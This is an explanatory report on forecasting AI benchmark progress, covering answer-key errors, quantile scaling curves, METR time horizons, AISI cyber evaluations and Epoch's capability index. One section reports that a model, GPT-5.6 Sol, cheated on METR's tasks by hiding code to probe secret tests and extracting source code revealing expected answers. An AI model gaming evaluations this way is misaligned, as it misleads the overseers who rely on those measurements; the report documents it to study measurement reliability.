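Even after allowing for faulty problems, GPT-5.2 Pro did much better on problems that some model had solved before than on never-solved ones. It solved 85% of the previously solved problems and 11% of the never-solved ones. The 11% is too low, since the model had no chance of getting credit on many of those problems. But even if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were in that group, its rate on the others would have been 4 out of 16, or 25%.

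A wrong answer key distorts best results and averages equally, and extra runs won't reveal the error. Forecasters who see a plateau should examine the failed answers. If several strong models independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, someone should check the key before treating the plateau as a limit.

### The forecast of 70% by mid-2026

In 2025, Epoch AI also projected that a model would reach 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. This seemed believable to Epoch AI because a model that reliably solved every problem that had been solved at least once would already score 57%.

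The record on the old version was GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, 20 points short of the 70% target, which the errors had probably made impossible to reach. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% by 12 June, before the deadline. Strict scoring should use the test that existed when Epoch AI made the forecast, and by that standard the forecast was too optimistic, although it was too cautious about mathematical ability.

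Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 in June. GPT-6 Astra then solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. LLM Reference, using Epoch AI's data file, lists a 29 September run in which GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem. The record on this tier, the hardest, rose from 13% to 100% within a year, although the correction accounts for some of the increase.

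Even the more generous reading of the October 2025 study would have given little reason to expect this. The share of problems ever solved failed completely as an upper bound, partly because of the errors and partly because newer models solved problems that no earlier model had.

### Mathematics is a favourable case

Exactly checkable answers make lucky guesses rare. They also give developers a clear signal for reinforcement learning, which may be one reason occasional successes became routine so quickly. Progress could be slower in work where success can't be checked automatically.

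A model can also lead in mathematics but trail in other fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra at a record 170 on its capability index for mathematics. Astra scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. New models solve roughly nine in ten of the previously solved Tier 4 mathematics problems, but a forecaster can't assume the same rate for software or office work without keeping a similar list of solved tasks there.

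Every Tier 4 problem has been solved at least once, so the share ever solved can't rise any further. Epoch AI has moved on to questions that no human has answered, including 68 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the problems in an earlier set of open questions. Such a benchmark starts with no solved problems, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a first success from other evidence.

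## Backtests over many models

A single benchmark yields too few records to tell a good forecasting method from a lucky one. A backtest on a leaderboard with results for many models is a stricter test. Two groups of researchers have run such backtests on the same six benchmarks. One group forecast a level near the top of all the models' scores, and the other forecast the scores of the best models at each date. Neither group compared its choice with an average over models, but one published data that allow a rough comparison.

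### A curve near the top of the scores

Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that closed in March 2025. Most of its entries are variants of a few dozen *base models*. A company trains a base model on a huge amount of text, and then the company or others train copies of it further, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. In the first three months of 2025, the leaderboard included 197 new variants of one base model, Meta's Llama 3 8B.

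The method first plots every variant as a point on a chart. The point's horizontal position, z, is the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used to train the base model, so all variants of Llama 3 8B have the same z. Its vertical position, y, is the variant's score on one benchmark. Each model has one score per benchmark, with no averaging over repeated runs.

The second step is to draw an S-shaped curve through the upper part of the cloud of points:

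q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here y₀ is the score at the bottom of the S and L is the height of the rise. The numbers a and β determine where the curve rises and how steeply. Zhang and colleagues keep β from being negative, so the curve never falls as training compute grows, and they cap y₀ + L at 100%.

The third step is to find the values of y₀, L, a and β that give the smallest total pinball loss. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the total, and a model below the curve adds 0.02 times its distance. In symbols, with τ = 0.98:

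loss = max( τ × (y − q), (τ − 1) × (y − q) )

To see why this leads to the 98th percentile, take 1,000 models with the same training compute and suppose that 30 of them are above the curve. Raising the curve by one point saves 30 × 0.98 = 29.4 and costs 970 × 0.02 = 19.4, so the curve should go up. If only ten models are above it, raising it saves 9.8 and costs 19.8, so it should come down. The two amounts are equal, at 19.6, when exactly 20 models, or 2%, are above the curve. (The researchers round off the sharp corner in the formula slightly, which makes the minimum easier to compute.)

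In the last step, the backtest, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, and the three quarters ending in September 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted the curve on one period and checked how many of the next period's models it covered, which gave three tests per benchmark.

### How well the curve held in the next quarter

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The table also lists the level of each curve at 10^24 training operations when the curve is fitted to all the periods together. Meta's Llama 3 8B took somewhat fewer operations to train, about 7 × 10^23 by the usual estimate.

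| Benchmark | Subject | Curve at 10^24 operations | Next-period coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | mixed reasoning puzzles | 70% | within 2 points |
| GPQA | hard science questions | 42% | within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 56% | within 2 points |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | 54% | within 2 points |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 83% | curve somewhat too low in the earliest test |
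| MATH Level 5 | hardest competition problems | 54% | curve too low, most of all in the earliest test |

If a 98% bound covers only 96% of new models, this 2-point error means that 4% of models exceed the bound, twice the share the forecaster intended.

The researchers compared the S-curve with three other ways of drawing a 98% bound. The simplest, the constant baseline, ignores training compute and uses one level for all models. Another uses a separate level for each band of compute, and the third is a flexible curve that can bend in more places. These are averages over the six benchmarks and three tests:

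| 98% bound | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level for all models | 4.1 points | 3.6 points | 0.0062 |
| One level per band of compute | 1.7 points | 2.8 points | 0.0050 |
| Flexible curve | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.0049 |
| S-curve | 1.8 points | 2.2 points | 0.0049 |

The S-curve reduced the coverage error from 3.6 points to 2.2 and the pinball loss by about a fifth. After one quarter, its error on new models was on average only slightly larger than on the models used for fitting. Separate levels for each band fitted the old models best, but their accuracy fell more on the new ones, which suggests that they were partly fitted to chance variation in the old period.

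Coverage alone would be a poor basis for this ranking, because a useless bound at a score of 100% would have a coverage error of 2 points and beat the S-curve, whose average error is 2.2. But if models score 40% on average, the pinball loss of that bound is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, more than twice the S-curve's. Because a bound's coverage can't be more than 2 points too high, the S-curve's average error also means that its coverage was more than 2 points too low in at least some tests.

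The curve failed on the benchmarks where further training improves a base model most. Zhang and colleagues compared official base models with the best variants built from them and found the largest gains on IFEval and MATH Level 5, and much smaller gains on the other four benchmarks. The method treats the base model's training compute as the limit on attainable scores. This works well for knowledge, where the base model already scores close to the curve, and badly where developers are quickly finding better ways to train a finished base model.

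Mathematics scores rose very fast. In a separate analysis by model size instead of compute, the researchers estimated that the 98% level for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Part of this rise came from developers training small models on far more text than before, which the curves based on compute take into account. But a forecast that treated the early mathematics curve as a lasting limit would have been far too low.

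### The case against using the maximum

Zhang and colleagues avoid the simpler method of drawing a curve through the highest score at each level of compute, partly because the expected maximum rises with the number of models. This is a serious problem on the leaderboard, where some base models had more than a hundred variants per quarter and others had about ten. A curve through the maxima would partly reflect how popular each base model was with hobbyists.

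Zhang and colleagues also describe an outlier, a variant of Llama 3.2 1B (a very small model) submitted under the name Benchmaxx. It scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best variants of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The researchers didn't investigate the cause, although the name suggests that the model's maker trained it for the tests. They argue that a real improvement in method usually spreads, so that several variants reach the new level, while an isolated high score may come from leaked test questions.

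Most of the protection against freak results comes from fitting one smooth curve to all the models in the period, so that hundreds of ordinary results at nearby levels of compute outweigh a single strange one. The 98th percentile gives less protection here than it seems to, because the leaderboard had only about 25 variants of Llama 3.2 1B per quarter. One freak result is 4% of a group that size, so the group's 98th percentile would be at or near it.

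They also prefer a quantile because a developer with a fixed budget wants to know what a competent team can reach with it, and the luckiest model ever trained is a poor guide to that. A 98th-percentile forecast can also be tested against later data, since 98% of new models should fall below it. A curve through past maxima can't be tested this way because it doesn't imply any particular share of future models above or below it.

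These reasons are good for someone planning a training run but weaker for someone who wants to know when any system will first reach a dangerous level of skill, because the exceptional 2% of models matter most for that question. If a real advance has to spread to several variants before the 98th percentile moves, a forecaster who follows the percentile will notice the advance late.

The comparison with the maximum also rests more on argument than on measurement. Zhang and colleagues report that quantile curves were much smoother and more stable than curves through the maxima, but their backtest compares only four 98% bounds and includes no curve through the maxima or the averages. In an illustration with artificial data, an ordinary least-squares fit, which follows the average, fell well short of the true upper limit, as expected when most models are below that limit.

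Some indirect evidence suggests that results near the top are easier to predict. Among the official base models, a model with more training compute quite often scored lower than one with less, but the upper edge of the variants' scores rose much more consistently with compute. A single base model can do badly for many reasons, such as failing to answer in the required format, but among dozens of variants at least a few will have avoided the problem.

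Zhang and colleagues also chose a smaller set of models spread evenly over the range of compute, and recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full evaluation budget. On GPQA and MuSR, about 5% was enough.

### How far ahead the quantile curves can see

Each of the three tests checked forecasts only one period ahead. If the true 98% level on a benchmark rises by 1 point a quarter, a test on the next quarter would barely detect the change, but a forecast for three years later that ignored it would be 12 points too low.

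In a longer check, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 further open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and compared them with the curves from the leaderboard. The old curves remained above the best new scores on nearly every benchmark. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where some models trained with a lot of compute scored well above the curve. This is encouraging for the other five benchmarks, but about 2 in every 100 models should score above a correct 98% bound. If almost none do, the bound is too high for that group of models. The researchers had chosen many of the extra models for their popularity, which may explain why few had extreme scores.

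The backtest also leaves out the hardest part of forecasting the frontier, which is predicting results for models that use more training compute than any earlier model. New frontier models often do, but the researchers tested each curve only in the range of compute that both periods shared, to keep the comparison fair. The developers of most frontier models also no longer publish the training compute, so a forecaster can't place these models on the chart.

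Zhang and colleagues had much less data on closed models whose compute is known. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose with compute, and the S-curve fitted them about as well as the flexible curve did. Scores on MATH Level 5 and on a set of mock competition problems did not rise with compute. The researchers didn't repeat the period-by-period test on these models.

On an older version of the leaderboard, the curves would have proved unreliable almost immediately. The attainable score jumped between the first period and the second on several of its six benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). By the third period, all six were saturated, and only MMLU still showed a clear benefit from more compute. The finding that four of six curves held for a quarter therefore depends partly on which six benchmarks the leaderboard's organisers had picked.

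### Six ways to forecast the best model

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the performance of frontier models directly, using methods that build on two earlier studies. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, related training compute to scores on a large collection of tasks and found that the combined score was predictable but scores on individual tasks were not. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used published results instead of training new models. They found that a single weighted combination of benchmark scores, the first principal component, accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, and that an S-curve could translate such combinations into scores on other tasks. That work aimed to predict the performance of the average model, whereas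 Pimpale and colleagues used the same tools to forecast the performance of the best models.

They compared six methods. Two of them fit an S-curve straight from release date or training compute to the benchmark score, using only the models on the frontier. The other four go through an intermediate measure of general ability, m. With release date as the starting point, the two steps are:

m = c × date + d

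score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(e₁ × m + f)))

The forecaster fits c and d to the frontier models only, because the aim is to predict the best model's ability on a given date. The second step uses all the models, assuming that the link between general ability and a benchmark score is the same for strong and weak models. For m, the researchers tried the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

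The table gives the root-mean-square error on later frontier models, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method predicted the principal component from the release date, then the benchmark score from the principal component. Its error was about a third smaller than that of predicting the score directly from the date. The first step is fitted to the best models, the second fits a typical relationship across all models, and both average over benchmarks. This result supports averaging over benchmarks when forecasting the best model's performance. It doesn't show that fitting the first step to the best models was better than fitting it to all of them, because every method in the comparison fitted its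 release-date trend to frontier models.

One model in the data shows the advantage of using several benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B, the highest scorer on MMLU-Pro, scores 1% on MATH Level 5, while its predecessor scores 38%. A mismatch between the newer model's answers and the marking program is a likelier explanation than a real loss of mathematical ability. A forecaster who follows only the best mathematics scores would ignore the 1%, but would then find no frontier model after June 2024. The other benchmarks still show that the leading models were improving.

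Release date works well only for forecasts about the best models. In another test, the researchers predicted the scores of all the models, good and bad, from a single measure:

| Measure | Error over all later models, in points |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Companies release small, cheap models all the time, so the date reveals little about a randomly chosen model. The published MMLU-Pro scores of the 38 models make this plain:

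| Release | Models | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 25% | 41% |
| January to early April 2024 | 12 | 28% | 45% |
| Mid-April to June 2024 | 12 | 43% | 54% |
| July to September 2024 | 5 | 39% | 56% |

The average fell in the last period because two of the five new models were Meta's Llama 3.2 in sizes of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The best score rose in every period. A forecast that each series would rise by as much in the next period as it had in the last is possible for two periods. It would have missed the average by about 12 and 19 points, and the best score by 5 and 7. A forecast of no change would also have been more accurate for the best score, with a mean miss of 5 points, compared with about 7 for the average. This is a crude test on one benchmark, with periods of unequal length, but it points to a general weakness of averages over models, since they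 change whenever companies release a different mix of sizes.

The evidence for the winning method is limited. On MMLU-Pro, only about nine of the 38 models were on the frontier when they came out, and about four of those came late enough to serve as test cases. If the misses were independent and followed a bell curve, an error figure based on four models would have a standard error of about 35% of its value. Pooling six benchmarks with four test cases each would reduce that to about 14%, but the same few large models lead on several benchmarks, so the real uncertainty is between these two figures. A one-third difference in error between two methods could therefore be partly due to chance.

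The Elo results also look noisy. Elo produced the second-best method when combined with release date and the worst when combined with compute. Some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. They used release date and Elo for their published January 2026 forecasts because nearly every frontier model had a public Elo rating.

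### One index or several

Zhang and colleagues found that three principal components accounted for about 95% of the variation among the models on the leaderboard, but only the first rose clearly with training compute. This supports using a single index to forecast overall progress. Forecasting results on a particular benchmark is harder, and three studies from 2026 suggest that it requires more than one number.

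Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the results of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks as of 6 July 2026. Four of the benchmarks concern practical work, such as professional assignments or customer service. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The error was 0.474 standard deviations when predicting from the plain average of the 11 and 0.433 when predicting from three separate factors. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, those errors are 4.7 and 4.3 points. Predicting from release date and model size alone gave an error equivalent to 7.4 points.

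The gain from extra factors is small but probably real. The 95% interval for the reduction in squared error excludes zero, and the factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average. The result depends on the type of statistical model. Methods based on decision trees did better with the single average, although they predicted the practical benchmarks less accurately with either input. All the scores came from the same day, so Zhu's test shows whether one index summarises existing models but can't show whether it forecasts future ones.

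Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) included a test over time in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that they could predict hidden scores best with two factors. The first factor is general ability, and every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction. The second separates benchmarks by subject rather than ranking models by strength, with programming and long documents at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other. A forecaster who uses only the first factor will therefore be too optimistic about some subjects and too pessimistic about others.

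For each of 27 models, they then fitted the method on earlier releases only, gave it some of the new model's scores and had it predict the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The figure for ten makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median of all 30 errors is about the fifth or sixth smallest of the 20 real errors. This hardly affects the figure for one known score, so a typical forecast based on past models and a single new result was wrong by about 9 points.

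This kind of forecast also starts later than the others, because it needs at least one test result from the new model. It can fill in that model's other results but can't predict how good the next model will be. Its inputs also lean towards best results, because about four fifths of the scores came from the developers themselves and the researchers normally kept the setting the developer had emphasised.

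In the third study, a single index was worse than no model of progress at all. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, examined ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks that can take many hours. At each moment, a run's score is the best result it has achieved so far, and the researchers averaged these scores over the tasks in each of ten categories. They fitted curves to the earlier part of the runs and predicted the scores near the end. To describe each model's abilities, they used components from its results on 29 other benchmarks:

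| Basis of the forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|
| One component | 4.9 |
| Three components | 3.2 |
| Five components | 2.3 |
| All 29 benchmarks | 2.5 |
| The model's last early score, unchanged | 3.1 |
| A separate curve for each model's own early scores | 2.5 |

Forecasting from one component gave a larger error than assuming no further progress. Two models with similar general ability can improve at quite different rates on a long task, and a single number can't represent both where a model starts and how fast it improves.

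The advantage of five components is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers had seen the later scores when they chose five. When they chose the number of components from the early scores alone, the error was between 2.4 and 2.5 points. A curve fitted to the model's own early scores, using no other benchmarks, did almost as well. When a forecaster already has results for the same model on the same tasks, those results are about as useful as the model's results on all other benchmarks.

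This study forecasts how the same models will score with more working time, so its forecasts don't cover future models. But its data show that an average over models can mislead. Between the first and last recorded intervals, the average score rose from 38.3% to 44.9%, while the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%. Fewer models were responsible for the rise by the end, so a forecaster who applied the average growth to every model would have predicted further gains for many that had stopped improving.

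## Forecasts made in advance and what followed

Dated forecasts avoid the hindsight that can affect a backtest. Most of them track the leading models, so they provide little evidence about averaging over all models. They do test other choices, such as which harness to use and how many years of data to include in the trend.

### Two predictions for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the best scores of AI agents in January 2026. They made two forecasts using release dates and Elo ratings, a method that came second of six in their backtest. For the low-elicitation forecast, they fitted the trend to 17 models they had run in one simple harness with a limit of 50 messages. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best scores on public leaderboards, regardless of harness.

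Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about the highest figure at the turn of the year. The same model scored 74.4% in the minimal harness that the benchmark's makers use to compare models.

| Harness | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score by then | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 74% | 20 points too low |
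| Best known | 87% | 81% | 6 points too high |

The forecast based on the best public results was much closer. The two simple harnesses aren't identical, and a looser step limit may explain part of the 20 points. But Devstral-2, an openly available model from December 2025, also averaged 63.8% in the minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues used, and it was not the leading model.

Both errors arose because newer models could do by themselves much of what an elaborate harness had done for older ones. In early 2025, a good harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% to 62%. The two trend lines implied a gap of 33 points a year later, but the actual gap was about 6. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because nearly all their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering. The forecast for the simple harness was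 too cautious, but the one for the best harness was not.

Faulty tasks may also have held down the best scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in some benchmarks limit the score a model can reach, citing a review of SWE-bench Verified. For example, if one task in ten rejected every correct solution, an agent that scored 81% would have solved 90% of the other tasks.

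For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 55% with the simple harness and 66% with the best one. They attributed the small gap to how little work people had put into harnesses for Cybench. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about three quarters of the exercises when it had ten attempts at each (pass@10). Because of the repeated attempts, this result can't show whether the 55% forecast was right, but it suggests that 66% was too low for a determined user.

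Their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was very uncertain because there was little data from which to project a trend. They expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Because that interval spans nearly eight years, the forecast is hard to prove wrong and of little use for planning.

### METR's time horizon

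METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known trend line that averages each model's runs and then follows only the leading models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each model attempts every task six times, and a fitted curve gives its probability of success at each task length. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

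GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success isn't 50% on every task of that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the horizon measure in March 2025, estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the trend might have sped up in 2024, and Ho and colleagues give the faster doubling time as four months. The table treats these two rates as competing forecasts. It starts from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and uses each rate to predict the horizons of later record holders. The measured values come from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's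 *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 2.7 hours | 5.7 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.3 hours | 8.0 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |

Forecasts using the four-month rate were almost exactly right for the first two models and too low for the third, though within the margin of error. Forecasts using the seven-month rate were too low each time. However, the starting value, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, is uncertain. If it was actually 106 minutes, the top of its 95% interval, even the seven-month forecasts would fall within all three models' intervals.

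Both forecasts average the runs in the same way and follow the same leading models. They differ only in the years of data they use, and this difference more than doubled the prediction for one year ahead. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced 2.4-fold growth.

That month, METR (2026) also published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. It had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

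| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old values for the earliest models. For the later periods, progress looked faster on the new tasks, although METR tested fewer models on them, and these were mostly but not all the same models as before. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The choice of starting year matters more than the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was a little over half the doubling time since 2019.

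A forecaster can trust the growth rate more than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but an error that affects long tasks more than short ones would. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out such an error, because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

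Errors in the statistical model can do the same. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction that had reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

Equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore come from measuring difficulty in human time. If so,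 horizons should have grown more slowly after models passed this range, but so far they have not.

Forecasts of reliable performance need the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Metavert lists it as 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, 66 for GPT-5.2 and 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon grew by only 4 minutes. The margins of error are wide (27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6), and METR considers the two long-run trends very similar. But over those two months, a forecast that applied the 50% horizon's growth to work needing 80% reliability would have been too optimistic.

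### How one model's horizon ran from 11 hours to over 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. On some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

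| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The results differ so much because a few long tasks determine a strong model's horizon. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, the 50% horizon equals the length of a task multiplied by the odds of success on it. If a model solves 40% of its 16-hour tasks, the odds are 2 to 3 and the horizon is about 11 hours. If reviewers accept the suspicious solutions and the success rate rises to 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the horizon is 304 hours. Excluding the suspicious attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

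GPT-5.6 Sol therefore can't be used to test the two growth rates. Sixteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every four months would give a time horizon of 16 hours, and doubling every seven months would give about 5. METR's usual rule gives a value between the two, and the other two treatments give values far above both. METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

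More runs would not have solved this. Averaging six attempts per task reduces the effect of luck, but if a model cheats in all six, the average is as misleading as a single result. METR had already warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### Hacking tasks and a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate and limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. It then fits a trend to the most capable models at each date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length at the first rate and nearly 6 times at the second.

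AISI left out one model at a time to check whether a single model was responsible for the faster trend, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out later, were both well above the 8-month and 4.7-month trends. Leaving models out shows how much a trend depends on each past result but gives little indication of how far the next model may depart from it, so a forecaster who took 4.1 to 5.0 months as the range for future doubling times would have been far too confident.

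AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, so AISI can tell only that the horizon is long. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do, especially the recent ones, so the trend is a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

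AISI also tests whether models can carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. In three of those attempts it completed the whole attack, which no model had done before. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps.

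The average of 22 steps is a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds. Ten attempts with that average contain 220 completed steps. All ten could have stopped at step 22, or six could have completed all 32 steps while the other four completed only 28 between them. In fact, three attempts completed the attack, which accounts for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. A forecaster who extended the trend in average steps to 32 would be predicting when every attempt succeeds, and that date would be much too late for the first success.

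Later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had solved before, in three of ten. The first three successes were enough to show when an AI could first carry out such an attack, but even the newer version failed The Last Ones in four of ten attempts, so it was not reliable enough for someone who needs the attack to work every time. Neither simulation had defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so these dates don't apply to well-protected networks.

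### Epoch AI's capability index

As leading models master one set of tasks after another, a trend on any single set soon ends. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind it, assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores on it rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Because only the difference between C and D matters, the researchers set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande,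 to zero. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.

The ability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. With α = 3, a year's rise at this rate would take a model from 50% to 84% on one benchmark, but only from 2% to 10% on a harder one and from 95% to 99% on an easier one. A straight line through raw scores would therefore predict too little progress when scores are low and too much when they are high, even if ability rises at a constant rate.

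The trend averages each model's results over questions and benchmarks, then includes only the models that had the highest ability when they were released. Kinds of task covered by several similar benchmarks count for more, so the average depends on what researchers have chosen to test. A single ability score also hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability implied, and worse on a benchmark that tests recognising places in pictures.

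Ho and colleagues checked the method by extending the trend from September 2024. They deliberately chose a bad moment for a forecast, just before the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low, because every later model that set a record was of this new type. When they allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Extending the overall rate of 0.55 from late 2025 therefore assumed that progress would slow somewhat.

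The old rate doesn't seem to have held through 2026. In November, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the published index, which uses a different scale. This was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. METR studied Anthropic's own version of the index that autumn and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After twelve months, a forecast from October 2025 that assumed the old rate would have been too low by almost a year's progress at that rate.

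METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That interpretation no longer fits when the internal models are included. An outside forecaster who tracks "the best model" is tracking the best released model, so changes in how long companies hold models back can look like changes in the rate of progress.

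There are two more reasons for caution. In simulations with no acceleration, the test that Ho and colleagues used to detect acceleration gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new version gives better-founded margins of error, but anyone scoring an old forecast should compare values from the same edition of the index.

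### What panels and individual forecasters expected

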